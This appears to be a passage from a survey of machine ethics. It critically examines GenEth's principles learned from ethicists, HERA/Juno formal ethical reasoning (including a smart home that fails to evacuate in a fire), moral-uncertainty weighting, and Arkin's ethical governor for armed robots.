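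If an ethicist enters two cases with identical scores but opposite answers, GenEth detects the contradiction. Unless one of the answers is wrong, the ethicist has to name a feature that distinguishes the cases or score an existing one more finely. When two ethicists disagree, the same procedure shows whether they see different features, score them differently or weigh them differently. One of the best things about the method is that it makes people give reasons. But it also makes consistency rather easy to achieve, since an ethicist determined to keep both answers can always think of another feature.

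GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that turns examples into logical rules. This method suits ethics, where agreed examples are scarce. People can also trace each clause of a rule back to the cases behind it, so a robot could justify an action by citing a similar case that ethicists had judged.

### What a handful of cases leaves out

The full driving principle comes from six cases. In case 5, the driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason, and in case 6 the driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake. The car should take over in both. The finished principle has five clauses, and one action is preferable to another if it meets any of them:

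1. It is better at staying in lane.
2. It is better at preventing a collision.
3. It is better at preventing imminent harm.
4. It is better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most one point worse at preventing harm.
5. It is at most one point worse on lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

These clauses give the right answer in all six cases but the wrong answer in some others. Suppose someone steps into the road and the driver swerves into an empty lane, while the automatic control would have stayed in its lane and hit the person. Clause 1 makes taking control preferable, and clause 3 makes leaving the driver in control preferable. GenEth treats this conflict as a tie, but an ethicist almost certainly would not.

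Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything an assisted driving system might do, and they expect more cases to refine the principle. One more case would probably fix this fault, but somebody has to think of it first. Similarly, nobody knew the Bristol robot had a problem until somebody saw it save the slower walker.

GenEth's design makes such gaps likely. It keeps each principle as general as the agreed cases allow, so the principle also applies to cases that no ethicist has been asked about. The Andersons call the resulting answers provisional. These answers are useful if the new case resembles the old ones, but they are hard to reconcile with the rule that machines should act only where ethicists agree.

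GenEth also produced a new principle for medication reminders. Under it, the robot should notify the overseer if doing so is at least one point better at avoiding harm, or at least three points better for the patient's benefit. It should also notify if doing so is at most one point worse at avoiding harm, at most one point worse for autonomy and at most three points worse for benefit. In an example from Anderson and Anderson, not notifying scores −1 for avoiding harm and +1 for autonomy, while notifying scores +1 for avoiding harm and −1 for autonomy. Notifying is two points better at avoiding harm, so the robot notifies. If the patient stood only to lose a moderate benefit, scored in the same way, notifying would be two points better for benefit rather than the required three, and the robot would not notify the overseer.

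Under this principle, the robot would report the man who refused the antibiotic because missing the medicine does him some harm, whereas under the earlier rule, his doctor should accept his decision. It makes no difference how carefully he has thought about his refusal, because the clause about harm doesn't include autonomy. Reporting him is defensible if the nurse then respects his wishes. Still, the two principles lead to different responses to the same refusal, even though both came from the same method and were meant to reflect what ethicists agree on.

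### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons tested GenEth's principles with an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the machine's answers with those of trained ethicists. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine counts as intelligent if a judge can't reliably distinguish its conversation from a person's. Allen and colleagues' ethical version compares machines with ordinary people, but the Andersons wanted a higher standard. They sometimes call their test verification, but it is an attempt at validation.

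Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions across four domains: medication reminders, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. (The paper puts 28 questions in each domain, but its totals fit only 28 altogether.) The ethicists chose the same action as the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%.

The paper reports that treatment refusal was the most contested domain and that agreement was particularly clear in the other three, but it gives no percentages by domain. On each of the 28 questions, a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the program, and on 17 all five did. The Andersons conclude that these ethicists share a consensus on all 28.

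The result is less impressive than it seems, because about 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from. Its principles fit those cases by design, so those questions test only whether other ethicists accept the answers it was given, not whether it can extend them to new cases. The paper does not report separate results for the two kinds of question.

One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four disagreed with it on 3, 3, 4 and 7 questions, so without the project's ethicist, agreement with the program falls to about 85%. Their 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with never more than two on the same one, so the four must have split evenly on six questions. The program had a majority on those six only because of the project's ethicist, who had helped to write the rules.

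The Andersons think clearer wording would have raised agreement, and it may well have. They also suggest that a principle could record how large a majority agreed on each case, which would be more informative than calling every majority a consensus.

The most awkward finding is that treatment refusal came at the bottom. The Andersons had begun with that dilemma partly because biomedical ethics had more consensus than other areas. They respond that people are unlikely to use an autonomous system in such a sensitive area. Their response follows from their rule about disagreement, but the finding also shows how unreliable an assumed consensus can be, even among people who know the field well.

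### A robot with more than medicine to think about

Anderson and Anderson imagine an assisted-living home with a care robot called ETHEL that does much more than give reminders. It charges its battery until helping residents becomes more important, then goes round asking whether anyone needs anything. When a resident in distress asks for a nurse, it stops to find one. Later it reminds a man to take a medicine that will keep him comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later, and the robot accepts the delay. By the time it reminds him again, he will soon be in serious pain if he doesn't take it. When he ignores the robot again, it explains the problem to him and then tells a nurse.

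Each time the robot chooses what to do, it ranks all its options by the principle and takes the best one, whether that is fetching a book or recharging. It has no separate ethical layer that steps in when something is wrong. The Andersons prefer this design because ethics is about finding the best action as well as avoiding bad ones. In their view, ethics may even require some harm, as when a robot looking after a small child pushes him over to stop him running in front of a car.

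In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) put much of this into practice in a simulation and on a real robot, a NAO. The robot has six possible actions: charging, looking for tasks, engaging with the patient, reminding, warning a patient who doesn't comply, and notifying an overseer. It scores each action on seven duties, including the three medical ones, keeping commitments and staying ready for use. It reads its battery level, listens for replies, watches for movement and uses what the overseer has entered, then sorts the actions about ten times a second.

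This is a much wider range of choices than walking to one of two tables. The scores also matter more, because the robot must now assign them itself from sensor readings. The ethicists agree on what to do once the scores are known, but their agreement does not show that a robot can recognise distress in a voice.

### Whose agreement counts

The Andersons' strongest reply to doubts about ethicists is that ethics is a field of expertise like any other. In an interview in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson says people overlook this because they make ethical decisions every day. He thinks most people are biased and inconsistent in these decisions and have a poor grasp of everything that matters to them. Susan Anderson wants applied ethicists who know the domain in question, so cars and care homes would need different experts.

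Ethicists are practised at spotting considerations that an engineer would miss, which is a good reason to consult them but a weaker reason to let them settle the matter for everyone else. Under the rule that the Andersons' first program learned, a doctor should accept a patient's fully autonomous refusal even though she knows more about antibiotics than he does. A patient could reasonably argue, in the same way, that five ethicists' expertise does not entitle them to decide when a robot in his bedroom should report him.

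This objection is harder to dismiss because the first rule relied on one published discussion and the later test on four people from outside the project. The Andersons do not explain in the 2014 paper how they chose the four. If all of them had trained in the same tradition, their agreement might reflect what they had read as much as what is right. Even wide agreement does not show that a judgment is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues made this point with the example of slavery, which the Andersons use to show that ethics makes progress.

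Other researchers would give the patient more say. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) brings together several machine ethicists, including the Andersons. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, wants designers to build in safety first and then let the robot adapt to each user's values. An autonomous wheelchair might let an impatient user steer, but take back control when he is about to hit someone. Poulsen reports a study in which 102 participants found this kind of adaptable care robot acceptable. That is evidence that people like the idea, but someone still has to decide when safety should override a user's preferences.

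Susan Anderson has since accepted a role for public opinion, at least for driverless cars. She and her husband used to hold that machines should not act autonomously in matters of life and death, because such decisions are controversial. In the 2021 interview she says she now sees driverless cars differently, because they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers. She adds that people might accept the cars more readily if the majority's view determined what they did in a fatal dilemma.

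She considers this consistent with the earlier position because humans made the decision when they gave the car its rules. But humans give rules to every machine of this kind, so if that were enough, the ban on machines deciding contested questions would exclude nothing. Her argument about the number of lives saved is much stronger, and in making it she effectively concedes that waiting for ethicists to agree can sometimes do more harm than going ahead without them.

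### When the robot is not supposed to decide

For contested cases, the Andersons recommend keeping a human involved in the decision. The medication robot suits this advice unusually well because one of its options is to notify a nurse. If it does so when it shouldn't, the nurse loses a few minutes and the patient loses some privacy.

Other machines don't have this option. Fabio Fossa, a philosopher who contributed to the 2019 collection, points out that a machine could freeze whenever it faced a moral question, but it would then no longer be autonomous and few people would want it. Ben Byford, another contributor, adds that in many domains people can't react quickly enough to take over. For example, a passenger who has been reading for an hour can't resolve a dilemma that the car hands over with only a second left to act.

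Michael Anderson replies to a related worry by saying that a machine caught between closely matched duties can pick either when time runs out. He recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky saying, "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time." This works for a real tie, and would have helped the wheeled robot in Bristol that wavered between two other robots. It doesn't help when ethicists disagree about the scores, because each side's scores will give the robot a clear but different answer.

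The robot also cannot tell when a case is contested. Susan Anderson says it never has to work out whether a situation is ethically significant, since its principle covers everything it does, however trivial. People are supposed to screen cases beforehand by keeping robots out of domains where there is no consensus. But disputes can also arise in ordinary tasks, as with Emma's request, and getting residents a drink is one of the services ETHEL offers on its rounds.

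### More recent work with experts

Researchers still consult experts about robot rules, but usually give them a smaller role than GenEth, which derives its code from experts' answers. For De Sanctis and colleagues' exercise robot, for example, experts commented on an existing code and helped to correct it.

Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) asked experts about values instead of cases. They reviewed the research literature for concerns about robots in healthcare, education and private homes, and listed the main topics and values. Two focus groups of technology ethics specialists then validated the list, and the researchers built the results into a web tool called the HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass.

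A list like this can help designers notice considerations they have missed. Experts can also agree on a list more easily than on a rule, because two of them can both include autonomy and well-being even if they disagree about what a robot should do when a patient refuses her medicine. The Andersons built GenEth to answer that question.

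## The smart home that would not evacuate: programming ethical theories

Researchers who don't want to choose between ethical theories can program several and use each one to judge the same situation. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a software library for doing this, and gives three reasons for the approach. An action that is acceptable under several theories is probably acceptable to more people. When the theories disagree, a robot can hesitate and ask someone. Designers can also give robots different personalities by giving them different theories.

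To use HERA, a programmer describes the situation as a small model. The model lists the possible actions and consequences, what causes what, which consequences the agent intends, and a number for how good or bad each consequence is. One thing counts as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Each ethical theory is a logical formula, and HERA checks which actions satisfy it.

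Lindner and colleagues tried this on the case of Mr Smith, whose care robot gets him to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. They gave his false belief a value of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. Their utilitarian principle permits only the action with the highest total, so the robot must lie, because lying totals +4 and honesty −5. Their Pareto principle forbids an action only if some alternative is better in one respect and worse in none. Lying leaves Mr Smith with a false belief and honesty leaves him in poor health, so the robot may do either. The principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, allows harm as a side effect of doing good but never as a means to it. It forbids the lie because the false belief is what makes Mr Smith exercise.

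### A video game before Christmas

*Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which three theories recommend three different actions. Christmas is near and a mother hasn't wrapped her presents. The computer that runs the house can remind her about the presents, do nothing, or turn on a video game, which keeps her child quiet but, in the model, is bad for the child.

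| Theory | What the house should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Turn on the game | The mother will watch her favourite show, which has a higher value than wrapping presents |
| Kantian | Turn on the game and remind her | The child will benefit from the presents |
| Double effect | Do nothing | Both other options use something bad for the child to achieve something good |

The Kantian theory is Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. In HERA's version, anyone whom an action uses as a means must also benefit from one of its goals. The house could also do nothing under this rule, because it would be using nobody. Doing nothing would satisfy two of the three theories, so a designer looking for the widest acceptance might choose it. Another designer might take the disagreement as a reason to ask the mother. The designer has to decide what to do with HERA's verdicts.

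### Five conditions and a light switch

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, rebuilt HERA inside an agent program called Juno so that a model checker could examine it. Juno updates its model as circumstances change. At night, for instance, the model no longer counts being able to see as a benefit to residents. Juno then works out which actions are permissible and selects one, or does nothing if there are none.

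Dennis and Fisher describe what went wrong when they gave a Juno house the principle of double effect. There is a fire and it is dark outside. The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The developers expected it to do both. Their model contained some common-sense causal links:

- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
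- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

They assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because lights use up resources, and +10 to people being safe. Turning on the lights and evacuating totals +9, while turning on the lights alone totals −1. Evacuating in the dark gets nobody out and totals 0, the same as doing nothing. A utilitarian house would therefore turn on the lights and evacuate.

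Under the principle of double effect, an action also has to meet conditions that have nothing to do with the total. It is permissible only if all five of these hold:

1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one of its intended consequences is good.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

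Having the lights on is worth −1, so it counts as a bad consequence. People need the lights to see their way out, which makes this bad consequence a means to their safety, and condition 4 forbids that. Making safety worth a million would not help, because condition 4 depends only on whether a consequence is good or bad, not on how good or bad it is. The remaining options fail condition 5 because none has a positive total. With no permissible action, Juno does nothing and the residents stay in the burning house. Condition 4 does not cause this problem by day, when nobody needs the lights, so a fire drill at noon would not have revealed it.

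Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to condition 4 and admit that they had not fully understood the principle's conditions. The simplified model they print seems to break two other conditions. It breaks condition 2 because it lists the lights being on as an intended consequence, despite giving that a negative value. It breaks condition 3 because the only consequence with a positive value, people being safe, is not listed as intended. The full model may not have these faults, but they are easy to miss even in half a page of logic.

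### Where to put the cost of the lights

The case in the Juno paper did not appear in print until 2024, partly because the researchers could not agree on a satisfactory remedy. In the 2021 paper, Dennis and colleagues report a proof that the house always evacuates if there is a fire, but only for the utilitarian and Kantian versions.

Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. The −1 is then assigned to using electricity, which doesn't help anyone find the door. That makes it a side effect, which condition 4 allows, and the total is still +9. A sample model in the 2021 paper already assigns the −1 this way.

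This is a sensible description of what is bad about leaving a light on, but it changes only the model. The house, the fire and the electricity bill are the same as before. A designer could excuse the robot's lie to Mr Smith in the same way, by moving the −1 from his false belief to the distress he will feel if he finds out. The harm would then be a side effect, and the principle of double effect would permit the lie. Most people would say, probably rightly, that deceiving someone is bad in itself and that a lit lamp isn't, but the designer has to make that judgement before applying the theory.

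Another possible remedy is to remove the penalty for using the lights during a fire. The 2021 model does this for leaving the house, which normally carries a small penalty but none in a fire. But the designer would then have to foresee every other emergency that could happen in the dark, such as a gas leak or a resident's heart attack.

### Why approval was not enough

Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to show that a system built from approved rules can still be wrong and needs further checking. Explicit rules are supposed to have the advantage that the people affected can read and approve them. Suppose the developers had gone through the model with a resident. She would probably have agreed that electricity has a small cost, that people need light to find their way out, and that a house should not use harm as a means. She could have approved every line and still got a house that left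 her in a fire, because the fault, which Dennis and Fisher themselves missed when they wrote the model, lay in how the lines combined.

This is only one case, and the theory involved is unusually strict. But simpler rules can also surprise the people who write them, as when the Bristol robot added up two people's safety scores and went to the person in less danger. Better consultation would help, though Dennis and Fisher point out that it can't always be thorough. It would probably help more to ask residents about behaviour as well as rules. Someone who can't follow a causal model can easily say that the house must evacuate in a fire, by day or by night, and a model checker can then test whether it does.

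### A pilotless aircraft with expected answers

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had already tested the ranked ethical concerns of their uncrewed aircraft in this way. The scenarios came from talks with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, according to their earlier paper on the project, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013). The researchers offered their ranking only to illustrate the method, so this code was also provisional.

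The aircraft normally follows the rules of the air. If it runs out of workable plans, a planner proposes new ones and marks which concerns each plan might violate. The program first compares the most serious violation in each plan, and if those are equally serious, it compares the rest. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has nowhere safe to land. The numbers show how serious each violation is, where 5 is the worst.

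| Landing site | What the plan puts at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with people in it | People (5), rule against low flying (2) |
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), rule against low flying (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), rule against low flying (2) |

The aircraft chooses the road. A pilot can say whether that is the right choice without reading any of the program.

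An apparent error in the 2013 paper shows why tests need expected answers. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead, an airport worker is standing to the right, and turning left would damage only the aircraft and some runway lights. In the text, Dennis and colleagues rank hitting the manned aircraft as the worst outcome and report that their program turned left. But the code printed in the paper has the four ranks in reverse order. A program that followed the printed code would drive straight into the manned aircraft, and a proof that it always picked the least unethical plan by its own ranking would still succeed. The reversal is presumably a slip in the write-up, but a test with turning left as the expected answer would catch it.

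The ranking is crude because it records whether a plan might violate a concern, but not how severe or likely the violation would be. A slight risk to one person in a field counts the same as near-certain injury to twenty. Someone must also think of each scenario in advance, which is an awkward limit for software meant to handle unforeseen situations.

### Whether several theories are more neutral than one

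Running several theories has a clear advantage over the single provisional code of the Bristol robots, because it shows when a decision depends on which theory is used. The mother with the unwrapped presents could see that her house has three defensible options. But all the theories are applied to the same model, so whoever writes the model influences every result.

The researchers' own examples show how much discretion this leaves the designer. In 2018 they counted playing video games as bad for the child, but in 2021 the same four people assumed that children benefited from playing in the evening, without harm. The 2021 model also assumes that children benefit when a parent wraps presents but not when a parent watches television. The Kantian house therefore turns on the games console to free a parent for wrapping, but not for television. In a footnote, Dennis and colleagues concede that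 someone could dispute this assumption. A designer who thought that rested parents were better company could change one entry, and the Kantian house would turn on the console to free a parent for television too.

The Kantian house also relies on utilitarianism for much of its everyday behaviour. The Kantian principle can only rule out actions, and on an ordinary evening with quiet children it does not rule out evacuating the house instead of turning on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore use the utilitarian principle to choose among the actions the Kantian one permits.

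HERA's verdicts also depend on how it defines a cause. Lindner and colleagues represent doing nothing as an action that never directly causes harm, although it may let harm happen. Asimov's first law, by contrast, explicitly forbids harm through inaction. In another of their examples, a boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the heaviest one into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits this because he would have drowned anyway, so by HERA's test throwing him overboard does not cause his death. Many people who accept the principle of double effect would be astonished by that, and might reasonably reply that the principle never permitted it and that they disagree with HERA's definition of a cause.

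Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that having to build each model by hand is a limitation, and they propose letting the robot learn what people value. They demonstrate this with a robot that doesn't know whether cakes and deaths are good or bad, and has to choose between baking a cake and killing three people. It starts out 50% confident that each action is permissible under the utilitarian principle. After it observes someone praising a cake and someone condemning a death, its confidence is 80% for baking and 20% for killing. More observations would reduce the 20%. But the programmers had decided in advance that people praise good things 80% of the time and bad things 20% of the time, and a robot in a household that praised cruelty would learn that cruelty is good.

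In its ethics statement, the Juno paper asks whose ethics such a system captures and who is left out of the consultation. It also warns against treating the software as a complete solution.

### Weighting the theories

A robot in an emergency can't stop at a list of conflicting verdicts. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which ethical theory is right, have proposed ways to turn the verdicts into a decision. The standard method gives each theory a credence, a weight between 0 and 1 for how far one trusts it, with all the weights adding up to 1. Each theory scores every action, and the robot takes the action with the highest weighted total:

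expected choiceworthiness of an action = sum over all theories of (credence in the theory × the theory's score for the action)

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe an imaginary firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save only one of two rooms. The left room holds scarce insulin that dozens of patients may need, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. Under utilitarianism, which has a credence of 0.6, the left room scores 1 and the right room scores 0. Under deontology, which has a credence of 0.4, the left room scores 0 and the right room scores 3. Multiplying each score by the theory's credence and adding the results gives the left room 0.6 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient.

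Szabo and Modgil argue that the weights should also depend on the circumstances. The robot has little time or computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian calculation about the insulin is unreliable. One of their methods therefore cuts utilitarianism's weight for the left room to 0.2, which lowers the room's total to 0.2.

The idea is reasonable, but it makes no difference in this example, because the right room already had the higher score. That was because deontology scored on a larger scale. If deontology had given the patient 1 instead of 3, the robot would have saved the insulin by 0.6 to 0.4 without the adjustment, and the patient by 0.4 to 0.2 with it. The decision therefore depends on how many points of duty equal a point of well-being, and Szabo and Modgil set aside the question of how to assign the scores. They also note that the standard method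 is open to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a theory that hardly anyone believes determines the decision because its scores are enormous. A theory with a credence of 0.01 would decide this case if it scored one of the rooms at minus a thousand.

Their adjustment can make the robot reject the option that scores highest under every theory. In another version of the fire, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under one theory, and they score 4 and 3 under the other. The left room scores higher under both. But the second theory has a simple rule about saving lives that can be applied reliably to the right room, so its weight there rises from 0.4 to about 0.87, while its weight for the left room stays at 0.4. The totals are 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot chooses the right room.

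Szabo and Modgil think this is acceptable. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, a statistical effect in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The comparison explains the arithmetic but gives no reason for the robot to go right. The right room wins largely because the theory with the higher numbers has more influence on the result. A supporter of either theory would have sent the robot left, and would probably not approve of a method that sent it right.

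Designers also have to choose among methods for handling the uncertainty. *MET* (2026), a system for moral reasoning by language models in several languages, lists five:

- commit to the most defensible theory
- compare the theories without combining them, much as HERA does
- choose the answer most probably right
- maximise expected value
- choose the least harmful outcome

In the hospital, before any adjustment for circumstances, a robot that followed the most credible theory would save the insulin, while one that maximised expected value would save the patient. Because the two methods can lead to different actions, choosing between them raises much the same problem as choosing a theory.

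### Recent work on formal machine ethics

HERA evaluated one action at a time, but a real evacuation takes several steps. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) extended this kind of evaluation to whole plans and studied how much computation it requires.

Other researchers have moved away from programmed theories. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes a trend towards reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Designers treat moral goodness as one more thing to reward. Knoks and Slavkovik object that it is often unclear what would make the resulting behaviour moral, and that the only justification for such a program's decision is that it maximised reward. A HERA robot can at least report which principle and condition an action violated, which is how Dennis and Fisher could trace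 their house's failure to a single −1.

Some researchers want to combine the two approaches. *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* (Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in Singapore in January 2026. In an invited talk, Elizaveta Tennant argued that learning alone is not enough, because a system may imitate good behaviour without understanding what is at stake. She proposed combining generative AI with methods that people can verify. Mizuki Oka, the other invited speaker, objected to imposing fixed ethics on machines at all, and wanted people and AI systems to develop shared meanings together.

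Fixed rules were also criticized at FEAR (2025), a workshop on formal ethical agents and robots held in Manchester that November. Vivek Nallur, who wrote the 2020 survey of machine ethics, argued that ethical requirements differ so much between places that no single robot could suit them all. He used a simulated home for an elderly resident to present a way of tuning a robot's character to its surroundings. Marina De Vos described software that uses agents' experience to revise a system's rules while the system is running.

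The FEAR (2026) call for papers lists the same topics as the previous year's, including how to specify and verify ethical behaviour. If a smart home's rules kept changing, a single new figure for the cost of electricity could invalidate a proof that the home would evacuate its occupants in a fire.

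## Military robots: taking the rules from the laws of war

Soldiers already have written rules about whom they may attack and when. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used those rules for armed robots, so he did not have to pick an ethical theory or ask ethicists for a new code. With funding from the US Army, he and his colleagues designed an ethical governor, software that checks each attack a robot proposes and blocks those that would break the rules.

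The rules come from the laws of war and from rules of engagement. The laws of war, also known as international humanitarian law, include treaties such as the Geneva Conventions and limit what any army may do. Rules of engagement are instructions that a military gives its own forces about when they may fire during a particular mission.

### How the governor works

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, took the name "ethical governor" from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. Their governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, much like the ethical layer later used in the Bristol robots.

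The program stores each rule as a constraint, with a note of where it came from, its full text and a logical formula. Prohibitions come from both the laws of war and the rules of engagement, but obligations to attack come only from the rules of engagement. The governor considers an attack only if someone has authorised the use of lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and if there is a military need. It then goes through four checks:

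1. The robot must be certain enough that it has identified a legitimate target. If it isn't, it can try to find out more.
2. The attack must not break any prohibition. A single violation is enough to block it.
3. At least one obligation must require the attack. Otherwise the robot holds its fire, even if the attack would be lawful.
4. The attack must be proportionate. The program searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and their property. If every combination does too much harm for a target of that importance, the robot does not fire.

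If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.

The design combines the two main families of ethical theory. The prohibitions are deontological, and the search for the least harmful attack is utilitarian. The search also follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which is stricter than the principle of double effect that caused problems for the smart home. Under Walzer's principle, attackers must try to keep the number of civilian deaths down, as well as not intend them.

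Arkin and colleagues treat holding fire as always permissible, so the governor has an easier task than the Bristol robots, whose first law did not let them stand by. This rules out many mistakes, but if the robot holds fire when a target is about to shoot a soldier, the soldier could be injured or killed.

### A funeral in the kill zone

Arkin and colleagues tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, a drone patrols a set route with permission to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside marked kill zones. The targets are fairly unimportant. The drone's ordinary software is set to attack every enemy it identifies, so that there are attacks for the governor to stop.

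Inside a kill zone, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery and proposes to attack them. The governor checks the prohibition on attacking cultural property, whose formula is true when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. The program counts the cemetery as a landmark, so it blocks the attack and passes the reason to the human commander.

The software worked as intended, but the programmers had to interpret the law even in this simple case. The text stored with the rule protects cultural property from attack and gives buildings devoted to religion, art and science as examples. A cemetery is not a building, and soldiers standing in one are not cultural property. The programmers decided that cemeteries count and that the rule also covers anyone within a distance they chose. These decisions are humane, but a military lawyer could dispute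 each of them.

The funeral did not affect the result. If the soldiers had been burying their dead in an open field, this prohibition would not have applied, though many people would still object to the attack for the same reason.

### The case for borrowing the law

In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, Arkin writes that he uses the law because people dispute which ethical framework is correct, but there is agreement on just war theory for the battlefield. Just war theory is the body of thought about when and how people may fight.

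The laws of war have an advantage over the codes in the earlier cases. States negotiated the treaties, and soldiers have to obey them with or without robots, so an engineer who programs them into a robot is not imposing a personal morality. Someone who objects to a constraint can look up the article behind it and argue that the programmer misread it. Nobody could challenge the Bristol robot's 1.5-metre threshold or the smart home's penalty for electric light in this way.

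However, the agreement is less complete than Arkin suggests. Only one side writes the rules of engagement, which determine the kill zones and the targets the robot must attack. Some countries have also not joined all the treaties. The United States, whose army paid for the governor, is not a party to the 1977 protocol that defines a civilian.

Researchers also have to choose which laws to encode. Arkin told Weng (2017) in an interview in *Technical challenges in machine ethics* that his team tried to encode only the laws of war relevant to a narrow task, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He wanted to keep such robots out of counterinsurgency, where fighters are hard to tell from civilians.

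Arkin has since used the same approach outside war. He described a small robot that sits with a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver and steps in if they start to shout or one of them walks out. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides, which are also written down and open to inspection but do not bind a patient as the Geneva Conventions bind a soldier. When he described it, his team was still running trials with older people to find out which rules were right.

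### Deciding who is a civilian

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues, for example, that a soldier can tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy fighter only by understanding what each intends.

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued that robots lacked three things they would need to tell civilians from combatants. Their sensors could detect a human being but little more. They had no common sense about what happens on a battlefield. And no treaty defined a civilian in a way that a programmer could turn into code, since the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant.

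Machine vision and reasoning have improved so much since 2012 that the first two objections are now much weaker. The third does not depend on the technology. A modern system could learn to recognise civilians from labelled examples instead of a definition, but the labellers' decisions would be much harder to look up than an article in a treaty.

Arkin and colleagues assumed that robots would one day identify targets accurately, and acknowledged that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. The governor's first check depends on that assumption, even though identifying targets is the hardest part of obeying the law.

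### Deciding how many deaths are too many

The law also forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. Sharkey divides this requirement into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm. The US military already used software called bugsplat for this. In Sharkey's example of a strike near a school with 200 children, such software might reduce the number killed to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all, which depends on what the target is worth and whether the deaths would turn the local population against the attackers.

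The governor's search through weapons and release positions is easier than deciding how much collateral damage to allow. For that decision, the prototype relied on a human to rate the target's importance from 1 to 5 and a table to convert the rating into a limit. The table allowed no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. Arkin's team described these values as hypothetical and had to invent them because the treaties contain no such table. The advantage of being able to look up the rules therefore doesn't extend to deciding the number of civilian deaths.

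In another of the team's simulations, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The program found a place to drop a bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack. A commander might well have made the same decision, but the program's decision depended on a number that a human had typed in before the mission and a limit that a programmer had made up.

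### Lawful and right

An attack can be lawful and still be wrong. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats legal compliance and ethical concerns as separate reasons for keeping weapons under human control. A robot that obeyed every treaty would meet the legal requirements without settling the ethical concerns.

This limit is visible in the laws of war themselves. The Martens clause, a passage in the treaties, covers cases that the written rules leave out and refers to "the dictates of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch thinks fully autonomous weapons would probably violate it. Arkin replies that the clause is hard to use until lawyers agree on what it means. That is a fair point, but it also weakens his case for borrowing the law, because applying part of the borrowed code requires answering the moral questions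 that the code was supposed to settle.

The rest of the law was also written for human readers. In his UNODA chapter, Arkin lists problems with ethical rules and laws in general: they are abstract, their terms change meaning with context, their instructions can be too vague to carry out, and they often conflict. Five years earlier, he and his colleagues had justified using a simple logic for the governor by arguing that the laws of war are fairly clear about what they require and forbid. Each description is accurate for some rules, because "do not attack a hospital" is fairly clear but "do not cause excessive harm" is not.

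### Sharkey's objection to the word "guilt"

Sharkey objected mainly to the language, because he feared that lawmakers who heard of an "ethical governor" would think the problem was nearly solved. He wrote that the governor depended entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. He also wrote that it had no means of drawing inferences. That goes too far, since the prototype did apply its formulas to the facts it received, although the simulation supplied those facts.

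He took his best example from another part of Arkin's design, which reduces the robot's access to weapons after unexpected harm. In one simulation, a drone bombs a target and expects no civilian harm, but two noncombatants die and a building is badly damaged. The program calculates a "guilt" score:

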